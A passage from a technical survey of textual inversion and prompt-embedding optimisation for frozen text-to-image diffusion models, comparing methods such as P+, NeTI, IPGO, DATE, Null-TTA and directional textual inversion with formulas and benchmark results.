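The two scores form a curve when plotted against each other. Vectors near real words produce images that fit the prompt but resemble the subject only loosely, and distant vectors do the opposite. The learning rate, the penalty, the number of vectors, the number of pictures and early stopping all move a result along this curve. In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) cut textual inversion from 5,000 steps to 500, which improved the fit to the prompt but reduced the likeness to the subject. They also estimated how densely real word embeddings surround each learned vector, and found that vectors from ordinary textual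 inversion always lay in much emptier regions than real words do.

It is less obvious why distance should hurt. The simplest explanation is that one vector can hold too little detail for a complex object, so training moves it to an unusual part of the embedding space to fit more in. In *Decoupled Guidance*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 39 subjects and 25 prompts for each. They measured how much of the image network's cross-attention went to each word when the prompt contained an ordinary noun such as "dog", and again when a learned S* replaced it. With the ordinary noun, attention was spread fairly evenly. S* received a median of 86%, and the words describing the scene shared less than 10%. In one example, attention to "purple", "rug" and "forest" dropped to almost nothing.

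The learned word's share of attention grew during training, while likeness rose and editability fell. Using five learned vectors instead of one made the imbalance worse, though the extra vectors should have eased any shortage of room. Wang and colleagues described the same competition for attention with prefixes in language models.

Kim, Park and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the vector's excessive length, which prevents the text encoder from adjusting it to its context. The two explanations may describe the same failure at two points in the model, since a vector that hardly changes in the encoder could well dominate the attention afterwards.

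### Where the method fails

Gal and colleagues acknowledge that the learned vector captures an object's general character but often gets its exact shape wrong. This may be acceptable for artwork but is a problem for product pictures. They tried to fix the shapes by fine-tuning the image model's weights after learning the pseudo-word. Shapes improved, but at normal guidance strength the model stopped following even simple prompts.

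The method also struggles with relations between two learned words. A prompt can combine a learned object with a learned style, but a prompt for two learned objects side by side tends to fail. The researchers suspect this is because each training picture shows a single subject at the centre. Training on scenes with several objects might help, but they did not try it.

The published examples are also somewhat better than the method's typical output, because for most of them the group generated 16 images per prompt and picked the best by hand. Its uncurated galleries vary in quality, though 16 images were typically enough to include several good ones. The group also learned a fairer substitute for the word "doctor" from a small, diverse set of pictures.

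### Finding the vector without backpropagation

Backpropagation through a large image model takes a lot of memory. Fei, Fan and Huang (2023), in *Gradient-Free Textual Inversion*, replaced it with an evolutionary search that only runs the model forwards. Searching all the coordinates of a word embedding this way is slow, so they wrote the vector as

e = e₀ + W q

where e₀ is a fixed starting point, q is a list of 256 numbers to search over, and W is a fixed matrix that turns q into a full-sized change to the embedding. They built W either from the main directions of variation in the vocabulary or from random numbers scaled to match the spread of real word embeddings.

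The starting point e₀ is a weighted average of the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, with more weight on words that CLIP scores as a better match for the pictures. In each round, the search draws 30 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over q, scores each by its noise-prediction error, and moves the distribution towards the best ones. All candidates in a round are tested at the same noise level, because otherwise one could score well just by drawing an easier level.

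Eight evaluators judged images for 50 subjects. They accepted 88.2% of the images from the gradient-free method as matching the subject, compared with 81.3% from ordinary textual inversion and 57.6% from an evolutionary search without the reduction to 256 numbers. The panel was small and judged only likeness. Fei and colleagues describe the gradient-free method and ordinary textual inversion as comparable on CLIP scores for both likeness and editability. They also repeated the test with two and three pseudo-words and again found that editing works better with one.

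The search saves memory but needs much more computation. A run takes 8,000 to 13,000 steps and scores each candidate on a batch of 20. If every step scores all 30 candidates, the shortest run needs 30 × 20 × 8,000 = 4.8 million noise predictions. The original method needs about 40,000, each with a backward pass. The search also has to feed arbitrary vectors into the model and read the predicted noise, so it can't work through a web service that accepts text and returns finished pictures.

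Another approach removes the search for each new subject. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion*, a 2026 paper, first produces pseudo-words in the usual way, then trains a small network to predict them from CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text. In its timing comparison, textual inversion takes 2,400 seconds, while three older methods that skip the per-subject search take 4 to 10 seconds. However, its training also fine-tunes the image model, so the generator is not frozen in the sense used here.

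### One vector per layer, or per denoising step

Extra vectors compete with the other words when they are all in the same prompt, but they need not when each part of the computation uses only one of them.

Voynov and colleagues gave some of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers the prompt "red cube" and the others "green lizard". When the coarse-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the fine-resolution layers "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. The coarse layers had determined the object and the fine layers its colour. Their method, P+, therefore learns a separate word embedding for each of the model's 16 cross-attention layers and gives each layer a version of the prompt containing its own embedding.

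P+ needs 500 training steps, compared with 5,000 for textual inversion. On two A100 processors, training takes about 15 minutes instead of 80. Each step takes nearly twice as long, presumably because the encoder has to process 16 versions of the prompt. In a user study, participants preferred P+ in 76% of answers about likeness and 73% of answers about fit to the prompt. Its vectors were also closer to those of real words. Because P+ learns separate vectors for different layers, it can also combine objects, for example by using vectors learned from a cat statue in the coarse layers and vectors learned from a skull-shaped mug in the fine ones.

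In *Multiresolution Textual Inversion*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) learned a separate vector for each range of noise levels, arguing that the network needs different information at different levels. When a picture of a cat is only slightly noisy, the network can already recognise the cat and needs information about texture. When the picture is nearly all noise, it needs information about the kind of object and the main colours. For a version of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* made of small plastic objects, the vector for the lowest noise level produced only buttons, while using just the vectors for high noise gave a realistic person with roughly the right colours and pose. They published no measurements.

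In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) divide the 1,000 noise levels into ten stages and learn one vector for each from a single picture. To find out what each stage controls, they changed the prompt partway through generation. Adding "yarn" to a prompt for a sphere during the first 200 steps changed the background but not the sphere, while adding it during the last 200 gave the sphere a woollen surface. The early stages control layout, the middle ones content, and the late ones material and style, so a user can borrow a material from another picture by replacing only the late vectors.

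Alaluf and colleagues split by layer and by time at once in a method called NeTI. With 16 layers and 50 denoising steps, that makes 800 vectors, too many to optimise one by one. They trained a small network of about 460,000 weights instead, which takes a layer and a step as input and outputs the matching word embedding. The file is about 2 megabytes. They added three further devices:

- The network's output always gets the length of a real word such as "teapot", which improved editability without hurting likeness.
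- A second output skips the text encoder. The program scales it to a fifth of the length of the encoder's own vector for S* and adds it there. It feeds only the attention values, which carry appearance, and leaves the keys, which decide where each word acts, unchanged.
- During training, the program randomly switches off part of the network's last hidden layer. A user can later switch off more or less of it, and so trade likeness for obedience without training again.

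In the NeTI paper's user study, 35 people scored images from 1 to 5, with a single score covering both likeness to the subject and fit to the prompt. Each method received 560 ratings. NeTI averaged 3.97, P+ 3.15 and textual inversion 2.77. DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the image model's own weights on the pictures, averaged 3.71 and needs several gigabytes of storage per subject.

### The methods that later papers still test

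Textual inversion, P+ and NeTI are still used as baselines. Kim, Park and colleagues compared against all three in December 2025, as did Kim, Shin and colleagues in July 2026, who added the directional variant. Neither group included the gradient-free search, multiresolution inversion or ProSpect. The table below shows the 2026 scores on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Likeness is similarity to the training pictures as measured by DINO, a vision model sensitive to differences between objects of the same kind. Higher is better in every column.

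| Method | What it learns | Likeness, whole picture | Likeness, subject only | Fit to the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One vector | 0.626 | 0.730 | 0.273 |
| P+ | One vector per layer | 0.605 | 0.740 | 0.308 |
| NeTI | A network giving a vector per layer and step | 0.641 | 0.764 | 0.291 |
| DreamBooth | The image model's weights | 0.649 | 0.779 | 0.300 |
| Decoupled Guidance | A pseudo-word with its own noise prediction | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.303 |

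P+ follows the prompt better than textual inversion, as Voynov and colleagues had found. Its likeness score is lower than textual inversion's on whole pictures and slightly higher when only the subject is scored. Whole-picture scores rise when a method copies the background of the training photos, which is usually a fault, so the subject-only column is the better guide. Kim, Park and colleagues used other scoring models on a closely related version of Stable Diffusion and found the same division, with NeTI much better on likeness (0.565 against 0.238) and P+ better on fit to the prompt (0.663 against 0.517).

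Decoupled Guidance takes the subject out of the competition for attention. It trains the pseudo-word in a prompt that contains nothing else. At generation, the image network makes one noise prediction from the pseudo-word alone (ε_f), one from an ordinary prompt such as "a dog in the snow" (ε_e), and one from the empty prompt (ε_∅). The system combines them:

ε̃ = ε_∅ + γ_e (ε_e − ε_∅) + γ_f (ε_f − ε_∅)

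This is ordinary guidance with two prompts, and the user can set the weights γ_e and γ_f separately after training. A mask computed from the network's attention limits the subject's term to the area where the subject appears and the scene's term to the rest.

The trade-off between likeness and fit to the prompt becomes milder but remains. Adding Kim, Shin and colleagues' method to DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised whole-picture likeness from 0.625 to 0.714 but lowered fit to the prompt from 0.309 to 0.285.

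## Raising a reward score by optimising the embeddings around a prompt

Textual inversion needs example images of what the user wants. A user who only wants a better image from an ordinary prompt often has none, so a reward model can replace the examples. It takes a finished image, usually with the prompt, and outputs a score. The optimiser searches for embedding vectors that raise this score while the generator stays frozen.

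Three reward models appear in most of these experiments. The CLIP score measures how well the picture fits the text, as in the editability tests of textual inversion. The LAION aesthetic predictor scores the image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt, by feeding CLIP's vector for the image into a small model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. HPSv2 predicts which images people would prefer. All three are neural networks, so backpropagation can compute how the score would change with each pixel.

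Ye and colleagues put learned vectors before and after the encoded prompt, as prefix and suffix embeddings. Their objective is

maximise E S(x₀, p), where the generator makes x₀ from [V_pre ; T(p) ; V_suff] and z_T

Here p is the prompt, T(p) the encoded prompt, V_pre and V_suff the learned vectors, z_T the starting noise, x₀ the finished image and S the reward model. E is the average over prompts. With one prompt and one fixed starting noise, there is only one image to score at a time.

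### Passing the gradient back through the sampler

Textual inversion can train on one noise level at a time, but a reward model needs a finished image, which takes perhaps 50 denoising steps, and the network reads the learned vectors at every one of them. With a deterministic sampler, one step is

x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε̃(x_t, t, c)

where a_t and b_t are fixed numbers and c is the lengthened encoded prompt. The vectors influence the image at every step, so the gradient of the reward is a sum over steps:

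∂S/∂c = Σ_t (∂S/∂x₀) · J₁ J₂ … J_{t−1} · b_t · ∂ε̃_t/∂c

Each J is the Jacobian of one step, a matrix that describes how a small change in the image before the step affects the image after it. A change made at the first step passes through 49 of these matrices before it reaches the finished image.

The full sum is hard to use because of memory use and unstable gradients, which *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) still lists as obstacles for flow-matching models, the newer relatives of diffusion models. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. A long product of Jacobians can also explode or vanish. For example, 50 steps would multiply a change by about 9,100 if each step enlarged it by 20%, or by about 0.000014 if each step shrank it by 20%.

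Memory is the easier problem. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) cut memory use from 512 GB to 15 GB by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. They were training weights, but gradients for embeddings pass through the same chain of steps. With full backpropagation, their model then collapsed within two epochs and its images lost their variety.

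The usual remedy is to run the sampler as normal but block the gradient before the last K steps. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), this made training faster and the results better, and the last step alone was often enough. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a video model's overall score was 53.16 when the gradient passed through one step, 54.36 with two, 55.05 with three and 55.38 with four, while peak memory use rose from 56 to 75 GB. The gain from the fourth step was about as large as the difference between repeated runs.

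A truncated gradient is biased. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows formally that the reward gives no guidance for the steps before the cut. Prabhudesai and colleagues vary the length of the chain at random to reduce the bias, and *You Only Look One Step* (2025) replaces the chain with a shortcut that differentiates at a single step. With a truncated gradient, the optimiser accounts only for how the embeddings affect the late steps, which refine details. The sampler uses the same embeddings at the early steps, which fix the layout, so the layout can change in ways the gradient did not measure.

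### The IPGO training loop

Ye and colleagues call their method Indirect Prompt Gradient Optimization, or IPGO. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Encode the prompt with the frozen text encoder.
2. Compute ten prefix vectors and ten suffix vectors from the trained parameters, and place them before and after the encoded prompt.
3. Generate an image of 512 × 512 pixels in 50 denoising steps with a guidance weight of 7.5, always from the same starting noise.
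4. Score the image with the reward model, and subtract a small penalty if the average of the lengthened sequence has moved away from the average of the original encoded prompt.
5. Backpropagate through the reward model and the last two denoising steps to the trained parameters.
6. Update the parameters with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and restore the limits that keep the vectors in a plausible region.
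7. Go back to step 2, for 50 epochs in all.

With one prompt, an epoch is one image and one update. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls by a tenth every ten epochs. The program clips gradients to a maximum norm of 1 so that one extreme value cannot move the vectors too far. IPGO trains 0.47 million parameters, far more than 20 vectors contain, because it builds the vectors from a larger learned basis. The run fits in 12 GB of memory, but each prompt takes as much computation as generating 50 ordinary images, plus the backward passes.

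The fixed starting noise makes the scores comparable from one epoch to the next, since only the vectors change. It also fits the vectors to one particular picture. Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2024), in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, tested how much this matters for a simpler method, which adjusts the encoded prompt and the unconditional embedding directly to raise the aesthetic score. They optimised for one prompt and one starting noise, then used the result with 65 other starting noises. The average aesthetic score rose for these as well, and the scores varied less. This is encouraging, though they tested only one prompt.

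Deckers and colleagues also found that optimising two simple measures of blur and sharpness for too long produced images with visible artefacts. Optimising the aesthetic score for too long did not, but the images could drift until they no longer fitted the prompt. The researchers therefore suggest showing users the images as they develop, so that users can decide when to stop.

### What the scores on 900 prompts measure

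Ye and colleagues tested IPGO with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, on 900 prompts. They took 300 from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and 300 each from DiffusionDB and Pick-a-Pic, two collections of prompts people wrote for image models. They ran IPGO separately for each prompt and each reward. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | What it changes | CLIP alignment | Aesthetics | Human preference |
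|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | Nothing | 0.258 | 5.17 | 0.270 |
| IPGO | Prefix and suffix embeddings | 0.302 | 6.02 | 0.286 |
| TextCraftor | The text encoder's weights | 0.297 | 5.84 | 0.283 |
| DRaFT-1 | The image network, through LoRA | 0.297 | 5.68 | 0.269 |
| DDPO | The image network, by reinforcement learning | 0.280 | 5.56 | 0.274 |
| DPO-Diffusion | The words of the prompt | 0.287 | 4.26 | 0.248 |
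| Promptist | The words of the prompt | 0.250 | 5.67 | 0.262 |
| ChatGPT-4o | The words of the prompt | 0.250 | 5.27 | 0.267 |

DRaFT-1 is a version of Clark and colleagues' method that passes the gradient back through only the last step. IPGO scored far higher than the raw prompt and slightly higher than the best rival, by about 2% on alignment, 3% on aesthetics and 1% on human preference. (The paper's text gives 2.4% and 2.7% for alignment, but its averages do not support those figures.) Across seven groups of prompts, three rewards and seven rivals, IPGO won 145 of 147 comparisons. It lost only to TextCraftor and DRaFT-1, on alignment for photographs of buildings. TextCraftor trains 123 million parameters, far more than IPGO, and ran on a much larger GPU.

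These scores are weak evidence of image quality, because each one is the reward that the optimiser was trying to raise, and a reward model has flaws that an optimiser can exploit to raise the score. Ye and colleagues report the best value that each method reached during training. The results show that optimising 20 extra vectors can raise a chosen score about as much as changing the weights.

The comparison with the raw prompt is also uneven, because IPGO generates 50 images and keeps the best score, while the raw prompt gets one image. Picking the best of 50 images made from different starting noise would raise the score without any optimisation, and the benchmark doesn't include this baseline. The prompt rewriters had a different disadvantage. ChatGPT-4o, for example, had a one-sentence instruction to improve the prompt and no gradient from the reward model.

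Ye and colleagues tested newer models only on the human preference reward, with 100 prompts from DiffusionDB. IPGO raised the score from 0.252 to 0.265 for SDXL, from 0.263 to 0.271 for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.262 to 0.273 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gains are similar, so the method does not depend on one model. With the raw prompts, SDXL scored below the older and smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is another reason to be careful about treating this score as a measure of image quality.

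### One prefix and suffix for many prompts

Fifty generations per prompt is expensive, so Ye and colleagues also trained one shared prefix and suffix on batches of prompts. The same vectors then have to suit a portrait and a landscape. Their extended method, IPGO+, adapts the vectors to each prompt through an attention step:

V′ = V + Attention(V, T(p), T(p))

The learned vectors V supply the queries, and the encoded prompt supplies the keys and values. Each learned vector therefore receives a weighted average of the prompt's vectors. This attention step has no weights to train, so IPGO+ has no more parameters than IPGO.

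The IPGO+ experiments used four prompt sets: 60 prompts about people, a mixture of 30 about people and 30 about natural scenes, prompts from DiffusionDB, and prompts from Pick-a-Pic. Training took 20 epochs, with 30 denoising steps per image and gradients through the last ten. Testing each set with batches of 4 and 10 prompts and with three rewards gave 24 settings. IPGO+ had the highest score in 18 of them, including one tie with TextCraftor, and the second highest in five.

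IPGO+ and TextCraftor scored almost the same on alignment, averaging 0.2840 and 0.2831, but IPGO+ had a wider lead on aesthetics, at 7.59 against 7.29. DRaFT-1 was a weak baseline here. With batches of four, it averaged 0.136 on alignment for the DiffusionDB prompts, about half of what the raw prompts scored in the earlier test, so its training had probably failed.

For prompts about people, shared vectors gave lower alignment than separate ones (about 0.289 against 0.316) but higher aesthetic scores (about 7.4 against 6.2). This makes sense if the aesthetic score rewards a general style that suits any prompt, while alignment depends on the particular prompt. The batch runs also made more updates, which may account for part of the difference. In example images, vectors trained on people and scenes carried a vivid or watercolour style over to prompts about animals, and averaging two sets of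 vectors blended their styles. Ye and colleagues give no scores for these examples.

### Adjusting the embeddings while the image forms

Another family of methods avoids the long chain by working inside a single generation. At any denoising step, the program can estimate the finished image from the noisy one. The noisy image is a known mixture of clean image and noise, so the estimate only has to subtract the predicted noise and rescale:

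x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̃) / √ᾱ_t

where ᾱ_t is a fixed number that says how much of the clean image is left at step t. Suppose √ᾱ_t is 0.8, so that √(1 − ᾱ_t) is 0.6. If one value in the noisy image is 1.1 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.0. The reward model scores this estimate, and the gradient has to pass through only one denoising step. Estimates from early steps are poor, because many different pictures still fit the noisy image.

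Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization*, use this shortcut to train reusable embeddings for editing photographs. They replace the reward model with an attribute classifier, such as one that detects a moustache. They add noise to a photograph, estimate the edited picture in one step, and adjust the embedding until the classifier detects the attribute, while a second loss keeps the rest of the picture the same. Training takes 100 to 200 images, and the embedding then works on other photographs and on drawings. When adding a moustache, their method changed the picture less than any of six rival methods (0.13 on a measure of visual difference, against 0.17 for the best rival), though an edit that did nothing would score even better on that measure.

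Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding, or DATE, changes the encoded prompt itself during generation. Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look for the encoded prompt that gives the best score for the estimated image, within a distance ρ of the current one. A full search at every step would be slow, so they take a single step in the direction of the gradient g:

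c_new = c + ρ · g / ‖g‖

For a small ρ, this step raises the score more than any other step of the same length. The paper uses ρ = 0.5. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so the encoded prompt can end up more than 0.5 from where it began. An extra penalty discourages this drift.

Updating at all 50 steps more than quadrupled the generation time, so Na and colleagues usually update at 10% of the steps. This takes as long as generating with 70 steps and no updates, and uses about 2.6 times the memory. They optimised for each of four scores separately and measured all four each time, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 captions from COCO. ImageReward and PickScore are also models of human preference. The first row is the fair comparison because it takes the same time.

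| Target of the optimisation | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (70 steps) | 5.37 | 0.3199 | 0.214 | 21.50 |
| Aesthetics | 5.58 | 0.3169 | 0.191 | 21.46 |
| CLIP | 5.35 | 0.3237 | 0.236 | 21.53 |
| ImageReward | 5.40 | 0.3224 | 0.479 | 21.53 |
| PickScore | 5.42 | 0.3225 | 0.275 | 21.93 |

Each target improved its own score most. The three targets that take the prompt into account also raised one another, while optimising for aesthetics lowered all three. In a separate check of 1,000 images, aesthetic and CLIP scores were almost uncorrelated, so prettier pictures were not usually more faithful to the prompt. With ImageReward as the target, updating at every step raised that score much further than a tenth of the updates did, to 1.297, but the CLIP score, which measures fit to the text, was 0.3224 in both cases.

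The gains were smaller on some newer models. DATE raised ImageReward from 0.728 to 0.910 on SDXL, from 1.002 to 1.046 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.963 to 0.977 on FLUX.

Each DATE update is specific to one image. For images made from the same prompt with different starting noise, the update directions were practically unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.05. A random update of the same kind had no effect on the scores. DATE therefore has to be rerun for each image, whereas IPGO+ produces vectors that a user can reuse.

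Um and Ye (2024), in *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, wanted to generate images the model would rarely produce for a given prompt, so their objective was low likelihood rather than a reward. They compared optimising the whole encoded prompt, the unconditional embedding, and the word embedding of one extra token added to the prompt. The extra token produced the least likely images and also the best fit to the text, with an ImageReward of 0.274, compared with 0.241 for the encoded prompt and 0.158 for the unconditional embedding. The extra token probably worked best because it leaves the word embeddings of the user's own prompt unchanged.

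Placing the token at the end of the prompt worked slightly better than at the start (CLIP scores of 31.74 and 31.55 out of 100), and one token worked better than two or four. These differences are small, and the ranking might change with another objective. Um and Ye also ran only three updates at every third denoising step, which may be too few for the unconditional embedding.

### Testing on rewards the optimiser never saw

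The unconditional embedding did much better when Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, gave it more updates and tighter limits. Their method, Null-TTA, optimises the encoded empty prompt at each denoising step. Writing ∅ for the original embedding and ∅′ for the learned one, the objective at step t is

maximise λ₁ R(x̂₀) − λ₂ k_t ‖ε̃(∅′) − ε̃(∅)‖² − (λ₂ / 2σ²) ‖∅′ − ∅‖²

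R is the reward for the estimated image, and k_t is a fixed weight for the step. The second term keeps the predicted noise close to what the unmodified model would predict, and the third keeps the embedding close to its starting point. As denoising proceeds, the estimate of the finished image becomes more reliable, so the number of updates per step grows from 5 to a maximum the user chooses, and the two penalties fade. With 100 denoising steps, the default schedule removes the penalties after 87 steps. After each round of updates, the program draws three candidates for the next noisy image and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward.

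Kim, Gouk and Hospedales checked for reward hacking by scoring the images with reward models not used in the optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when an optimiser raises a score through flaws in the reward model without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the target, so the other three columns are held-out rewards. DNO optimises the noise in the sampling process, and DAS generates several candidates in parallel and favours the promising ones.

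| Method | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.339 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.396 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.871 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.946 |

DNO raised the target a good deal, but its aesthetics score fell below that of the unsteered model and ImageReward hardly rose, which is the pattern the test is meant to catch. Null-TTA had the highest score in every column. This is better evidence than IPGO's scores, although the held-out rewards are not independent. Na and colleagues found a moderate correlation between ImageReward and PickScore, so a flawed image that scores too high on one may also score too high on the other.

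Human judges also preferred Null-TTA. In a blind study with 16 participants and 800 comparisons, people ranked its image first 42% of the time, compared with 31% for DNO and 27% for DAS. The study had no images from the unsteered model, so it does not show how much any of the three methods improves on a plain prompt. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of test for another way of steering a frozen generator, optimising the starting noise of FLUX.

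Null-TTA is slow. With HPSv2 as the target, it took 4 minutes 33 seconds per image to reach a score of 0.347 with up to 25 updates per step, and 17 minutes to reach 0.428 with up to 115. DNO took almost 20 minutes to reach 0.375.

The method can also work with a reward that has no gradient. The program adds small random changes to the embedding, measures how the score responds, and combines the results into an estimated gradient. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales used this to reduce the file size of the compressed image. The average size fell from 81 to 34 kilobytes, partly because the pictures got worse. ImageReward dropped from 0.338 to −0.893 and the aesthetic score from 5.24 to 4.65.

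Kim, Gouk and Hospedales credit their good results on held-out rewards to optimising in a text embedding space. In their view, directions in this space correspond to meanings, so the optimiser can't easily find the meaningless noise patterns that fool a reward model. Their ablation suggests that the limit on distance matters at least as much. With HPSv2 as the target, they loosened this limit by raising σ² in the third term from 0.01 to 0.05. The target score hardly changed, from 0.346 to 0.340, but ImageReward fell from 0.741 to 0.303, below the unsteered model's 0.332.

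## Keeping the length and direction of learned vectors within range

Null-TTA limits how far its embedding can move from its starting point. A vector can move by growing longer or by turning, and the two changes affect a text encoder differently. Kim, Park and colleagues attribute much of ordinary textual inversion's poor editability to the length of its pseudo-word vectors, which is often above 20, compared with an average of 0.4 for the vocabulary.

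The length of a word's vector seems to carry little of the word's meaning. In CLIP's vocabulary, the five tokens closest to "apple" by cosine similarity, which ignores length, are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By straight-line distance, which also depends on length, the closest are an invisible formatting character and strings such as "altrin" and "lestwe". Small changes to the length of a word's vector left the generated picture almost the same, but a fiftyfold change disrupts the encoder.

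### What excess length does inside the text encoder

The text encoders in these image models are stacks of pre-norm blocks, which normalise a vector before computing with it. Each block computes

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + F_ℓ(Norm(x_ℓ))

where x_ℓ is the vector at one position, Norm rescales it to a fixed size, and F_ℓ is an attention or feedforward computation. The block then adds its result to the original vector, which still has its full length. Excess length does harm at both steps.

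The encoder can lose track of where the word stands in the sentence. CLIP marks each position by adding a position vector p to the word embedding. If the embedding has length m and direction v, the sum is m·v + p, and the effect of p after normalisation shrinks in proportion to one over the length:

‖Norm(m·v + p) − Norm(m·v)‖ ≈ constant × ‖p‖ / m

Suppose p has length 0.4 and is perpendicular to the word embedding. If the embedding is also 0.4 long, adding p turns it by 45°. If the embedding is 20 long, adding p turns it by only 1.1°, so the normalised vector is almost the same at every position.

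Kim, Park and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a token's position from the first normalised vector. It was always right for ordinary word embeddings, but its accuracy fell quickly when they lengthened an embedding beyond its natural scale, and was close to zero for pseudo-words from textual inversion. This problem affects only encoders that add a position vector. Gemma, the encoder in SANA 1.5, instead rotates the queries and keys inside attention, so excess length cannot obscure the position in this way.

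Excess length also makes a vector harder to turn. Because F_ℓ reads a normalised input, its output has a maximum size B_ℓ however long the original vector is. Adding an update of that size to a vector of length ‖x_ℓ‖ can turn it by at most arcsin(B_ℓ / ‖x_ℓ‖). If S is the sum of the maximum updates over all blocks, and the starting length ‖x₀‖ is greater than S, the total turn obeys

angle ≤ 90° × S / (‖x₀‖ − S)

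If S is 6, a vector of length 20 can turn by at most 90° × 6/14 ≈ 39° in the whole encoder, and a vector of length 60 by at most 10°. The formula sets no limit for a vector of length 0.4, and the other words in the prompt can change its direction completely. The encoder has to be able to turn vectors in this way to give "dog" different vectors in "a watercolour of a dog" and "a photo of a dog".

In the measurements, the long pseudo-words from ordinary textual inversion turned by an average of 21.3° per block, and pseudo-words with a normal length turned by 33.5°. The long vectors turned less, as predicted, but still substantially. A turn of 21.3° requires an update of at least 36% of the vector's current length, and three such updates add up to more than the starting length. The condition ‖x₀‖ > S therefore probably fails for real pseudo-words, so the formula describes a tendency and does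 not set an actual limit at length 20.

### Fixing the length and learning only the direction

The remedy, Directional Textual Inversion, keeps the embedding at a normal length and trains only its direction. It writes the embedding as m*·v, where m* is a fixed length and v is a vector of length one, which is a point on a sphere. Training goes as follows:

1. Set m* to the average length of the vocabulary's embeddings.
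2. Take the embedding of a class word such as "dog", scale it to length one, and use it as the starting value of v. Keep a fixed copy, μ.
3. Run an ordinary textual inversion step with the embedding m*·v, and compute the gradient of the noise-prediction error with respect to v.
4. Subtract κμ from the gradient, where κ is a small constant. This adds a steady pull towards the class word.
5. Remove the part of the gradient that points along v, since it would only change the length: g ← g − (g·v)v. This is the tangent projection.
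6. Divide g by its own length, so that every step has the same size.
7. Move v by a small step η against g, rescale it to length one, and return to step 3.

For example, let v be (1, 0), the gradient (3, 4) and η 0.1, and leave out the pull. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space gives (0, 4), and dividing that by its length gives (0, 1). The step moves v to (1, −0.1), and rescaling to unit length gives (0.995, −0.0995). If m* is 0.4, the embedding moves from (0.4, 0) to (0.398, −0.040) and keeps its length of 0.4. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.005, each step turns the vector by about 0.3°.

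The pull toward the class word comes from a prior, an assumption made before training about which directions are likely. The prior is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ μ·v). Its negative logarithm adds −κ μ·v to the loss, and the gradient of this term is always −κμ. Textual inversion's closeness penalty also ties the vector to the class word, but it limits length and direction together.

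The table gives results on Stable Diffusion XL, with 40 prompts and four images per prompt for each subject. DINOv2, a vision model, scored likeness, and SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, scored fit to the prompt. CrossInit is a variant of textual inversion that starts from the text encoder's output for the class word and adds its own penalty.

| Variant | Likeness | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
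| Ordinary textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| The same vectors, rescaled to average length after training | 0.243 | 0.466 |
| CrossInit | 0.545 | 0.464 |
| Directional, average length, κ = 0.0001 (the default) | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Directional, no pull (κ = 0) | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Directional, κ = 0.0005 | 0.278 | 0.688 |
| Directional, length 5 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Directional, length of the shortest word embedding | 0.030 | 0.074 |
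| AdamW steps, then rescaling to length one | 0.335 | 0.463 |

Rescaling the vectors after training improved fit to the prompt but cut likeness by more than half. Training at a fixed length with no pull reached a similar fit and kept far more likeness. The directions that ordinary training finds therefore seem to work well only at the excessive length, so the limit on length has to apply during training.

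A stronger pull mainly trades likeness for fit to the prompt. Raising κ from 0 to 0.0005 raised fit to the prompt from 0.436 to 0.688 and lowered likeness from 0.507 to 0.278. The choice of class word also affects this trade-off. When a vision-language model chose the words based on the training pictures, likeness rose to 0.520 and fit to the prompt fell to 0.391.

Vectors can be too short as well as too long, and those as short as the shortest word embedding failed almost completely. Kim, Park and colleagues cite the AdamW row, which differs from the default only in its optimiser, as evidence for the tangent projection. This evidence is weak because AdamW also rescales each coordinate separately and carries momentum from earlier steps.

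On Stable Diffusion XL, the method improves fit to the prompt but loses likeness, so it may only be trading one for the other. The results on SANA 1.5 are better evidence of an overall gain. On the 1.6-billion-weight version, likeness was almost the same as with textual inversion (0.479 and 0.480), while fit to the prompt rose from 0.621 to 0.744. On the 4.8-billion-weight version, fit rose from 0.646 to 0.757, again with likeness unchanged. CrossInit lost likeness on both versions without improving fit.

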